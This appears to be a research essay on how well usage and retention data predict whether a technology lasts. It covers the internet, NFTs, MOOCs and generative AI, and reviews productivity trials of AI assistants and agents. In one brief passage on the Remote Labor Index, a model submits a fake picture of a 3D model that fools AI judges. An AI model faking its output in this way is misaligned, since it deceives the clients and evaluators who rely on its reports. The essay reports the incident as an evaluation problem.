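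Over four and a half years, the share of adults using the internet grew eightfold, while the share who had quit rose by only a few percentage points. About 60% of adults tried it for the first time in that period, and the share currently using it rose by 57 percentage points, a net gain of about 94 users for every 100 newcomers.

Growth was fast enough to make this figure too favorable, but then it stopped. Converge Digest's *Pew Research Center Tracks "Net Evaders" and "Net Dropouts"* (2003) reports that the share of Americans online had hovered between 57% and 61% since late 2001. The second service in the invented example would have collapsed at this point, but the internet kept most of its users. Pew Research Center's *The Shifting Internet Population Recasts the Digital Divide Debate* (2003) reports that 42% of adults were offline in spring 2002, and that 17% of those had once been users.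 That is about 7% of all adults, or one in nine of those who had ever been online.

Many people who quit the internet were still interested in it. Pew Research Center's *The Ever-Shifting Internet Population* found that the most common reason for quitting was no longer having a computer, while others had moved house or lost the job where they went online. Almost two-thirds of those who had quit expected to return. Two surveys that year gave very different estimates of the share of current users who had once gone offline for an extended period and come back, 27% and 44%. A retention curve that treats everyone who leaves as permanently lost would not have counted these returns.

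Mobile phones show the same pattern for a consumer device. *Comparing internet and mobile phone usage* (Rice and Katz, 2003) found that 14.2% of Americans who had ever had a mobile phone by March 2000 no longer had one, almost the same as the 14.9% who had given up the internet. The former phone owners' reasons sound like complaints about a failing product. Of the 97 who answered, 78% rated excessive complexity as an important reason for stopping and 53% said the phone was not useful. About half of the former internet users who answered said the internet was not useful.

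Surveys that question different people at each date can hide how many people stop using a technology and later return to it. Anderson, in *The value of mixed method longitudinal panel studies in ICT research*, used a British survey that interviewed the same people three times between 1998 and 2001. Someone with home internet access at the first interview had roughly an 81% chance of still having it at the second. Those who had it at both had a 98% chance of having it at the third, so dropout had almost stopped in this group. Of those who lost access after the first interview, about half had it again by the third. Among mobile phone users, 8% dropped out after the first interview, and about half of those came back.

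People who had hardly used the internet were the most likely to lose their connection. Anderson looked at 54 cases in which someone had a home connection but did not use it, and in 36 the connection was gone by the next interview. This supports the idea that people found it hard to imagine the internet's value before trying it properly. If so, low early retention partly reflected how few people had done that.

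Unlike subscription figures, ownership figures for devices can keep rising whether or not the devices are used, because people still own a device they don't use. Pew Research Center contrasts the radio and the telephone in the Great Depression. The share of American homes with a radio rose from 46% in 1930 to 82% ten years later, while the share with a telephone fell because telephones required monthly payments that some families could no longer afford. Both technologies lasted, so a fall in paying users during a recession is weak evidence that a technology will not last.

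### Which measures told them apart

Usage totals were a poor way to distinguish lasting technologies from the others, because crypto apps and MOOCs grew as impressively as the internet had. Dollar volume was the worst measure, since a few thousand fake trades could double it. The share of people who had quit, measured at a single date, would have ranked the internet of 1995 below NFTs near their peak. Asking people why they had quit would not have helped much.

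The number of extra active users per 100 newcomers worked much better. It was about 94 for the internet from 1995 to 2000, about 4 for the leading NFT collections from August 2021 to February 2022, and below zero for the Harvard and MIT courses. The NFT figure rises to 22 if the period starts in April 2021, a quiet month. The definitions of "active" also differ, since an NFT account had to trade within the month while a learner had a whole year to take a course. But the courses had the lowest figure despite the more generous definition, so definitions are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

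The clearest evidence came when new users stopped arriving or prices fell. American internet use held steady through the stall that began in late 2001, while the NFT market lost most of its traders. Such evidence is available only after the boom. During a boom, it is probably best to compare successive cohorts of users the same length of time after they started, as the MOOC data allow, and to check whether use depends on a resale price.

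In 1995, even accurate retention data would have wrongly suggested that the internet would not last. Low retention seems most worrying when later cohorts are doing worse than earlier ones and people are leaving a product that is already cheap and easy to reach. MOOCs met both conditions. The early internet was expensive, slow and awkward to use, but all of these problems could be reduced.

These conclusions rest on very few cases, because hardly anyone kept the right records. The NFT data exist because blockchains are public, and the MOOC data because two universities shared theirs with researchers. Katz and colleagues say they came across internet dropouts "serendipitously", in surveys about other things. A poster to the Nettime mailing list, text warez (2000), looked for research on people who had stopped using the internet and found studies of students who had dropped out of school because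 they spent too much time online. The only work the poster knew of on people who had quit the internet was Katz and Aspden's. Nobody can put a number on the likelihood ratio for good retention from two lasting technologies and three others, some of which lack proper cohort data. It does look considerably higher than the ratio for fast growth in sign-ups, which is probably close to 1.

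## Usage and retention of generative AI

Generative AI has gained users faster than NFTs, crypto apps or online courses did, but fast growth is weak evidence that a technology will last. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. Unlike total sign-ups, a weekly count excludes people who have stopped using ChatGPT, but it can still grow while many users leave if enough new ones join.

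### How many people use it, and for what

In a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, the share who used generative AI rose every quarter, from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). Two companion series show that, in the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% of employed adults used it for their jobs (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*) and 54.8% of all working-age adults used it outside work (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*).

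*How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimates that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it weekly and about a quarter use it daily. Heavy use seems to be growing fast. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polls by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos in which the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The total number of users grew much more slowly, so many of the new near-daily users had probably been using AI already. This comparison will be hard to extend because the highest answer Epoch has offered since October is "5 or more days".

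People mostly use chatbots for everyday tasks. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) found that 58% of users had looked up information with AI in the past week, 32% had used it for help with writing, 30% for advice, and only 18% for technical tasks. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a study of 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans, found that about 30% of use was for work. None of these uses depends on reselling anything, so generative AI passes the resale test that NFTs and crypto apps failed.

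In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe the use of generative AI at work as "widespread but shallow". They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. No single task had a usage rate as high as 70%.

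Shallow use could mean that the technology is still spreading or that it has little to offer the people who ignore it. Bick and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because experienced users use generative AI for more tasks. They suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn the tool and then find other uses for it. This explanation fits the data, but people who started early may also have been keener to begin with.

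### Why the estimates differ

Depending on the survey, AI use among businesses looks either fairly rare or nearly universal. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three figures. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organization regularly used AI. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses in the payment records of Ramp, a company spending platform, paid for an AI product. In the spring, 19.8% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks.

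All three figures can be right. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organizations with revenue above $1 billion. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp figure as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's data cover only its own customers, who may well be keener on new software than other firms. On the other hand, the data leave out businesses whose staff use only free tools or AI features inside other software.

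Estimates of AI use vary widely with the unit counted, even when the surveys cover the same country and the same few months. The figures below describe the US between November 2025 and January 2026. Most come from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. The second figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

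| What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by how many people they employ | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses large language models (the kind behind chatbots), according to its executives | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI of any kind, according to its executives | 78% |

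Most American firms have fewer than five employees, while the largest 1% employ more than half of all workers. Large firms use AI more, so a survey that counts every firm equally gives a low figure. Allen thinks differences in the unit and the sample probably explain most of the variation. The Census Bureau's weighted figure makes this doubtful, because weighting closes only 14 percentage points of the 60-point gap between the first and last rows.

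Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from who answers the surveys and what they count as AI use. Allen suggests that Census survey respondents may be thinking only of substantial uses, and about a tenth of them say they don't know. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

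Estimates of AI use also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Census Bureau first asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use by this measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18%, though firms had not changed what they were doing.

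A second change had no obvious effect. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in October 2026, after an executive order. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) shows use rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Use was 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two surveys with the new name.

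Small movements in these series can mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling at the largest companies, from about 14% to 12%. Willison redrew it a year later with the broader question. Use at companies with at least 250 employees had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October, so the 2025 dip was not the start of an NFT-style exit.

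Polls of individuals have similar problems. In Epoch AI's polling of registered voters in late 2025, about 39% said they used AI tools at least "once or twice a week", but when asked about particular services, roughly 57% said they had used at least one in the past week. Naming the services may have reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had ever used AI and 23% used it regularly, while another YouGov survey, which gave voice assistants as an example of AI, found that 81% had used it. *How many Americans are using AI* (USAFacts, 2026) reports that in a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 57% said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months.

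Changes within one consistently worded series are therefore more informative than the level of any single estimate, and most such series are rising. The Stanford lab follows three surveys of use at work. Two show continued growth, but one, by Hartley and colleagues, shows a decline. The lab also reports that firms in most of seven countries, led by those in the US, Britain and Germany, expect to use less generative AI in future but more of other kinds of AI.

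That forecast is probably the most pessimistic evidence in the recent surveys. Firms have predicted their AI use well six months ahead. In the winter of 2025–26 they expected the Census figure to reach 22%, and it was 21.8% in late July. Nobody knows yet how well they predict it three years ahead.

### How many users stay

OpenAI has published some cohort data, but not a retention curve. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows a sample of people who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

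These figures are weaker evidence of retention than they seem. The number of tasks someone has tried can never fall, even if they leave. The average number of messages can rise even if many people leave. For example, if half of a cohort quit and the other half sent three times as many messages, the average over the whole cohort would rise 50%. It is also unclear from OpenAI's description whether the average includes people who quit. If it doesn't, it can't show how many people stayed. OpenAI also excluded anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days.

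Payment records come closer to a real retention curve. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*, which uses older credit card data, found that 89% of paying ChatGPT customers were still paying after one quarter and 74% after three. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, kept nearly 85% after one quarter. Most other AI tools kept 20% to 40% after three quarters.

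Earnest also cites an analysis by Dan McCarthy, a marketing professor, who found that newer ChatGPT customers were staying at higher rates than average and that some former customers were returning. The Harvard and MIT courses showed the opposite pattern. This comparison is one of the better pieces of evidence that generative AI will last, because a rush of new customers is unlikely to explain it. Data on customers who joined in 2026 would make it more convincing.

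The newest figures come from YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, which uses emailed receipts from a panel of Americans. Among about 41,000 people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of December 2025, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. YipitData warns that it may have missed some cancellations, which would make retention look too high. The group also includes long-standing subscribers, who had already shown that they liked the product, so a group of only new subscribers would probably have had lower retention.

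Most users don't pay. For them, the best available check on retention is a rough version of Katz and Aspden's measure for the internet: the share of people who have tried something and then stopped. YouGov's figure of 63% who had ever used AI dates from February 2026. That same month, 52% of adults had used an AI platform in the past week, according to an Edison Research survey reported by PPC Land (2026). Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) gives 50% for the next poll, in spring. So between a sixth and a fifth of those who had ever tried AI had not used it that week.

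The equivalent figure for the internet was 50% in 1995 and 15% in 2000. The comparison is loose, since it combines different pollsters' questions, and someone who skipped a week has not necessarily quit. Still, it suggests that generative AI has not had the early internet's dropout problem. This is to be expected, since people can try a chatbot in seconds on a phone they already own.

The clearest test of whether a technology will last is whether people keep using it after new users stop arriving. The internet passed this test after 2001. No one has been able to apply it to generative AI, which is still growing, so all of its retention figures come from the boom.

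### Leaving a product and leaving the technology

YipitData also followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. Its figures imply the following position six months later.

| What they were paying for in June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Both ChatGPT and Claude | 67.5% |
| Only Claude | 24.7% |
| Only ChatGPT | 5.0% |
| Neither | 2.8% |

ChatGPT lost 27.5% of this group, a high churn rate for a subscription, but nine-tenths of the people who dropped it were still paying for Claude. Only 2.8% of the group had stopped paying for both, and some of those may have moved to a free version or another company's chatbot. OpenAI lost customers, but almost none of that loss suggests that people will stop using generative AI.

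People who pay for two chatbots are unusually enthusiastic, and they made up only about 6% of the ChatGPT subscribers in the panel. About 20% of those who paid only for ChatGPT had stopped paying for it. YipitData did not trace where they went, so anywhere from almost none to all of them could have given up on paid AI altogether.

Retention is much worse for individual AI models. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, cites a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. After five months, models had kept from under 10% to about 40% of their customers. Tunguz estimates that business software typically keeps around 90% over that period, and Facebook and Instagram keep about 80%.

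Customers who need the technology and keep switching to the best version of it would be expected to produce low retention numbers like these, even though the numbers alone would look like signs of a fad. Tunguz estimates that a model remains the best for only 41 days on average, and developers can switch with little effort. A developer who moves to a newer model counts as having left the old one, presumably even if the same company makes both.

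Ramp's data show the same thing among businesses. The share paying for OpenAI's products levelled off after late 2025, as the FRED Blog describes, while the share paying for Anthropic's grew until Anthropic overtook it. The share paying for AI from any company kept rising, so a chart of OpenAI alone would have wrongly suggested that businesses were losing interest.

High churn between products is still bad news for some investors. If customers can leave this easily, companies may be unable to charge much for even a very useful technology. The smaller tools in Earnest's data may turn out like the dot-com retailers that failed while online shopping grew.

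### Net revenue retention

Companies that sell to businesses often report retention in money instead of customers. Net revenue retention compares what a group of existing customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier:

net revenue retention = (spending now by customers from a year ago ÷ their spending then) × 100%

Customers who have left count as spending nothing now, and new customers are left out. A figure of 100% means that increased spending by some customers exactly offsets the spending lost when others cut back or leave.

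Anthropic's existing customers were spending about 900% of what they had spent a year earlier, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, which takes the figure from the company's IPO filing. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies, had estimated 140%, with an upper limit of 170%.

The net revenue retention figure is strong evidence that large customers increased their use, but weak evidence about how many customers stayed. Suppose a company has 10 large customers who spend $100,000 each and 1,000 small ones who spend $100 each, for a total of $1.1 million. A year later, every small customer has left and each large one spends $990,000. Total spending is now $9.9 million, so net revenue retention is 900%, even though 99% of customers have left. If all the small customers had stayed and spent the same amount, net revenue retention would have been 909%.

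Anthropic's revenue is similarly concentrated. About 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000, provided 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026, and some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Many of the smaller customers could leave without changing the overall retention figure much. Someone who subscribed in January and cancelled in May would not affect it, because they were not a customer a year ago.

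Gross revenue retention and the share of customers who stayed would both reveal such losses. Gross revenue retention counts spending reductions and customer departures but ignores spending increases, so it can never exceed 100%. In the example, it would be 91%, and the share of customers who stayed would be 1%. Anthropic could settle most of the doubt by publishing both measures separately for large and small customers.

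### Whether the use is genuine

Sceptics can accept all these numbers and still argue that real demand is lower. People may use generative AI because it is free, because it comes with software they already have, or because their employer requires it. Some employees may also use it more than they need to because their managers want to see high usage.

Free use is the most serious of these concerns. Bloomberg's figures imply that about one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays. The proportion has risen since February, when OpenAI reported 50 million individual subscribers among 900 million users, or about one in eighteen, although the newer count may include business users. Free use shows that people find a chatbot worth their time, but it does not show that they would pay what it costs to run. Advertising may cover that cost instead, as it does for web search, and OpenAI has begun testing advertisements.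 Even paying customers may be subsidized, if companies charge them less than it costs to serve them.

The best evidence would come from charging a random group of users enough to cover costs and seeing how many stayed. OpenAI could also reduce the free allowance for a random group. Neither test would require waiting for a crash.

Bundling AI into existing software mainly makes the companies' own user counts less reliable. Meta has claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI, which it has built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Epoch AI points out that some of these people may have opened it once by accident. In Epoch AI's late 2025 poll, about 35% of US registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Google's Gemini, with Meta AI far behind both. ChatGPT's lead suggests that bundling does not explain most use, because ChatGPT had no comparable base of existing software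 to build on. However, most of Meta's users are outside the US, so the poll cannot show how many of the billion use Meta AI intentionally. A count of people who deliberately started a conversation on several different days would be better evidence.

Employer requirements cannot explain most personal use. More working-age adults use generative AI in their own time than for work, and many who use it for work chose it themselves. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of people who had used AI for work, half used their own subscription or none, and a third used only a service their employer provided or paid for. Employers do have some influence. Gallup has found that employees use AI more when their organization integrates it and their manager supports it, and Bick and colleagues found signs that people who take up AI at work go on to use it at home. To separate choice from obligation, researchers could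 study what happens to use when a company drops a requirement to use AI, or when employees move to a firm that never had one.

Pressure to use more AI would inflate measures of the amount of use more than counts of users. AI companies bill many business customers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and employees who want to look busy can generate tokens at little cost to themselves. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical firms. OpenAI treats this as a sign of deeper use, but some of it could be waste, since an AI agent that repeats a task ten times uses more tokens than one that gets it right the first time.

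Wash trading distorted the NFT figures in a similar way, inflating dollar volume far more than the number of trades. Nobody has shown a similar distortion for generative AI, and businesses that pay for wasted tokens have a reason to stop, whereas wash traders were often paying themselves. But a firm may take a year or more to notice the waste. Net revenue retention would rise by the same amount whether or not the extra tokens were useful, so better evidence would be each firm's spending before and after it stopped rewarding heavy use, along with how much of the AI's output people kept.

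## Controlled experiments on usefulness

Usage figures show that people use a tool, but not how much it helps them. In 2018, during the excitement over blockchain, three specialists in evaluating aid projects, John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, looked for evidence that it had helped anyone. They searched the internet for uses of blockchain in international development and documented 43, many with grand claims about results. They found no evidence for those claims, and none of the practical lessons available for other technologies. They also contacted several blockchain companies by email, by phone and in person, but none would share data on its results (quoted in Vota, 2018, *Blockchain Use Case Failure*).

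This does not prove that the projects failed. Vota's article was headlined "Zero Impact Found", and a reader suggested that "Zero Impact Measured" would be more accurate. Burg commented that the three had not set out to debunk anything. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, attributed the lack of data partly to the newness of the technology, but it also saw a worrying trend of start-ups announcing successful pilots without figures to support them. FinDev Gateway's *Closing the “Blockchain for Development” Evidence Gap* (2018) adds that, in most cases, organizations would probably have been better off with a simpler, centralized database. Vota gives the example of a much-publicized World Food Programme project that had only one organization on its blockchain. The critic David Gerard therefore concluded that it amounted to four copies of the same database.

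### What a randomised trial measures

Promoters of a new technology often offer testimonials instead of results. BlockStart, an EU-funded programme that ran blockchain pilots with small businesses, reported a net promoter score of over 90%, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The score is the share of people who would warmly recommend something minus the share who would not. The participants were evidently pleased, but the score does not show whether an ordinary database would have worked just as well for them.

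AI companies publish testimonials too. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, an engineer at the software company Vercel said his team had used it to finish, in a few days, projects they had spent weeks on with other models. Franzen (2026) points out in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic selected the accounts it published. The new model may have sped up the work, but the team had already spent weeks on the projects, and nobody knows how much longer they would have taken without it.

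A randomised controlled trial supplies the missing comparison. Chance decides who gets the tool (the treatment group) and who works without it (the control group). As *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains, researchers can then credit a difference in results to the tool and not to differences that existed beforehand, such as keener workers choosing to use it. The usual measure is:

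effect = (average result with the tool − average result without it) ÷ average result without it

If workers with the tool resolve 2.3 customer problems an hour and workers without it resolve 2.0, the effect is 15%. But one group may have better workers by chance, especially when the groups are small. Researchers therefore also report a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, the tool may have made no difference.

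A trial measures only a tool's average effect on one outcome, for the people who took part, compared with what they would otherwise have used. In many workplace trials, the treatment is just an offer of the tool, so the average includes workers who ignored it.

### Early studies of assistants

The first well-known studies looked at chatbots and at assistants that suggest code or replies. Noy and Zhang (2023) studied writing, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support, and Peng and colleagues (2023) studied programming. Cui and colleagues then ran a much larger trial with programmers. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews this work, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) gives more detail on the programming trials.

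| Study | Who took part | What they did | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | Short writing tasks, such as press releases | 40% less time and 18% higher quality |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 developers | Built a small web server | 56% less time |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | About 5,200 support workers | Answered customers' questions | 14–15% more problems resolved per hour |
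| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three large companies | Their normal work | 26% more tasks completed |

In the customer-support study, the company gave the assistant to different workers at different times, and the researchers compared those who had it with those still waiting. This is weaker evidence than a full randomised trial, because managers may have had reasons for choosing who went first, but it is much stronger than a testimonial.

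*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes Cui and colleagues' result as roughly half the earlier figure for programmers. The drop was larger than that, because the two percentages measure different things. The earlier figure is a 56% reduction in time per task, which lets a programmer complete more than twice as many tasks in an hour. Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase in completed tasks, which corresponds to only about 21% less time per task.

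Some drop was to be expected, because a programmer's week includes meetings and other work that a coding assistant does not speed up, and a small program written from scratch is an easy case for AI. Researchers at GitHub, which sells the assistant, ran the earlier trial. The figure from Cui and colleagues is the better guide to what a company could have expected from those tools.

Less experienced people gained the most. The newest support workers resolved 34% more problems per hour, and Noy and Zhang found the largest time savings among less skilled writers. A good suggestion from an assistant helps people more when they don't already know the answer. In the trial by Cui and colleagues, senior developers who knew their company's code well gained little or nothing.

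### Experienced developers and the selection problem

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that AI slowed down some experienced developers. It recruited 16 people who worked on mature open-source projects. The trial's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, reports that they had worked on these projects for an average of five years and completed 246 tasks. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models of the time.

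METR (2026) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. If METR had relied on testimonials, it would have concluded that AI helped. The trial was small, however, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been slight.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, submitting more than 800 tasks in total. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these results alone do not establish that AI sped up either group.

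METR thinks the true benefit was larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

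An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the rest to four, which saves 35% of the time. If the developer leaves three of the four-hour tasks out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining seven tasks is only 24%.

AI was only one reason for the refusals, since METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran AI agents also often did other work while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

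METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest a "material acceleration" from recent models. METR's longer account calls the same data only very weak evidence about how much the benefit had grown, which seems fairer. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

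### Trials of AI agents

An AI agent does work itself instead of suggesting text or code for a person to use. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied one in customer service at Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent while another 345 worked without it. The agent could handle only standardized enquiries, which made up 5.8% of the study's 680,676 chats. Workers took over from it when necessary and handled the other chats themselves.

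The agent made chats 3.2% shorter overall, with no clear change in quality. Chats about standardized enquiries were 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings for the other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers with an agent could give those customers more attention.

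Wang and colleagues also compared chats that the agent had started with similar ones in the control group.

| How the agent's chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 points lower |
| Monitoring software called in the worker for a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change |
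| Monitoring software called in the worker because the customer was upset | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 points lower |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 points lower |

This comparison is weaker than the main trial because the chats that the agent finished alone were not selected at random. They were probably easier than average, even though Wang and colleagues matched them with control chats on twelve characteristics. Customers whose chats the agent finished alone did not come back more often, so Wang and colleagues suspect that these customers disliked how the agent communicated rather than the solutions it gave.

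Chat length is also an imperfect measure of labour. When an agent finishes alone, the worker can do something else for most of that time. The 3.2% figure may therefore understate how much work the agent saved.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned some students an agent that edited their code. The others got a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about how their own code worked.

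All the students then had to add features using only the chatbot for help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started with better code. After adjusting for that difference, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent group did worse. The students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Since everyone had some form of AI, the trial cannot show how either group would have compared with people working without it.

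### Why the results differ

Experience may help differently with agents than with assistants. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, students who knew more about web programming did better with the chatbot, but novices did as well as experts with the agent. The experts still understood their code better. An employer who looked only at the finished game would have missed this difference in understanding, which could matter when something broke.

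The choice of task matters at least as much. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave 758 management consultants tasks of apparently similar difficulty. AI improved their work on most of them, but on one task chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The researchers called the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do well a "jagged frontier". The developers in METR's study knew much about their projects that an AI model would have had to work out from the code. Trials that use self-contained tasks remove this advantage. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), for example, gave participants a task that required no knowledge of any industry. This makes it easier to compare people with different amounts of schooling, but most jobs depend partly on knowing the context.

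Trials also take so long to run and publish that they often test outdated models. That experiment and Balepur and colleagues' both used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and the Taobao agent dates from May 2024. Most trials published in 2026 therefore provide little direct evidence about the models people were using by then. METR came closest to testing two generations of models in the same way. For the ten developers who returned, its estimate went from a slowdown to an 18% time saving, but the selection problem makes it hard to know how much of the change came from better AI.

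Results also depend on how researchers measure quality. If Alibaba had counted only repeat contacts, the agent would have seemed as good as a person, but the ratings suggested customers liked it less. Some of METR's developers said they wrote different amounts of documentation, or ran different tests, depending on whether they had AI. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a study in which an initial gain in programming speed came with a lasting increase in code complexity. Complex code is harder to change, so some of the time saved at first may be lost later.

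### The Remote Labor Index

Researchers can rerun a fixed set of tasks on each new model much faster than they can organize a trial. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work, which human evaluators compare with a professional's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

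The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 that November, compared with about 21% for two other leading models.

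Some of this progress came from the way the evaluators ran the models. In July, a second agent examined the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for the other models. The evaluators had run only 218 of the 240 projects when US export controls interrupted the test, but the score would still have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22.

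Human judges make the index expensive to run, but AI judges proved unreliable. They overrated GPT-5.5, a newer model, by a factor of almost three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model.

The index measures whether AI can replace a freelancer, not whether it can help one, so it has no control group. A freelancer might save many hours with a model that could not finish a single project alone. The 41.3% score also does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote jobs, because the index leaves out projects that involve physical work or talking to the client, and it covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance platform that supplied most of the projects.

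An agent's value to a client also depends on the cost of its failures. Suppose a client tries an agent first on a $200 project and hires a freelancer if the agent fails. At a 2.5% success rate, this saves money on average only if running the agent and checking its work cost less than $5 in total. At 41.3%, the limit is about $83. An agent that fails on most projects can therefore be worth trying if its work is cheap to check.

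Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models the following month, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still leave too much undone for an employer to accept the result.

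### From faster tasks to lasting value

A trial showing that a tool makes individual workers faster does not show that their firm will produce more. If programmers write code faster but reviewers check it no faster, unreviewed changes will pile up. Measuring the effect on a whole firm would require giving the tool to some firms and not others, or using productivity data, which are messier.

The benefit can also shrink when everyone has the tool. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites research that found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. Each developer may have become more productive, but users had limited time for new applications.

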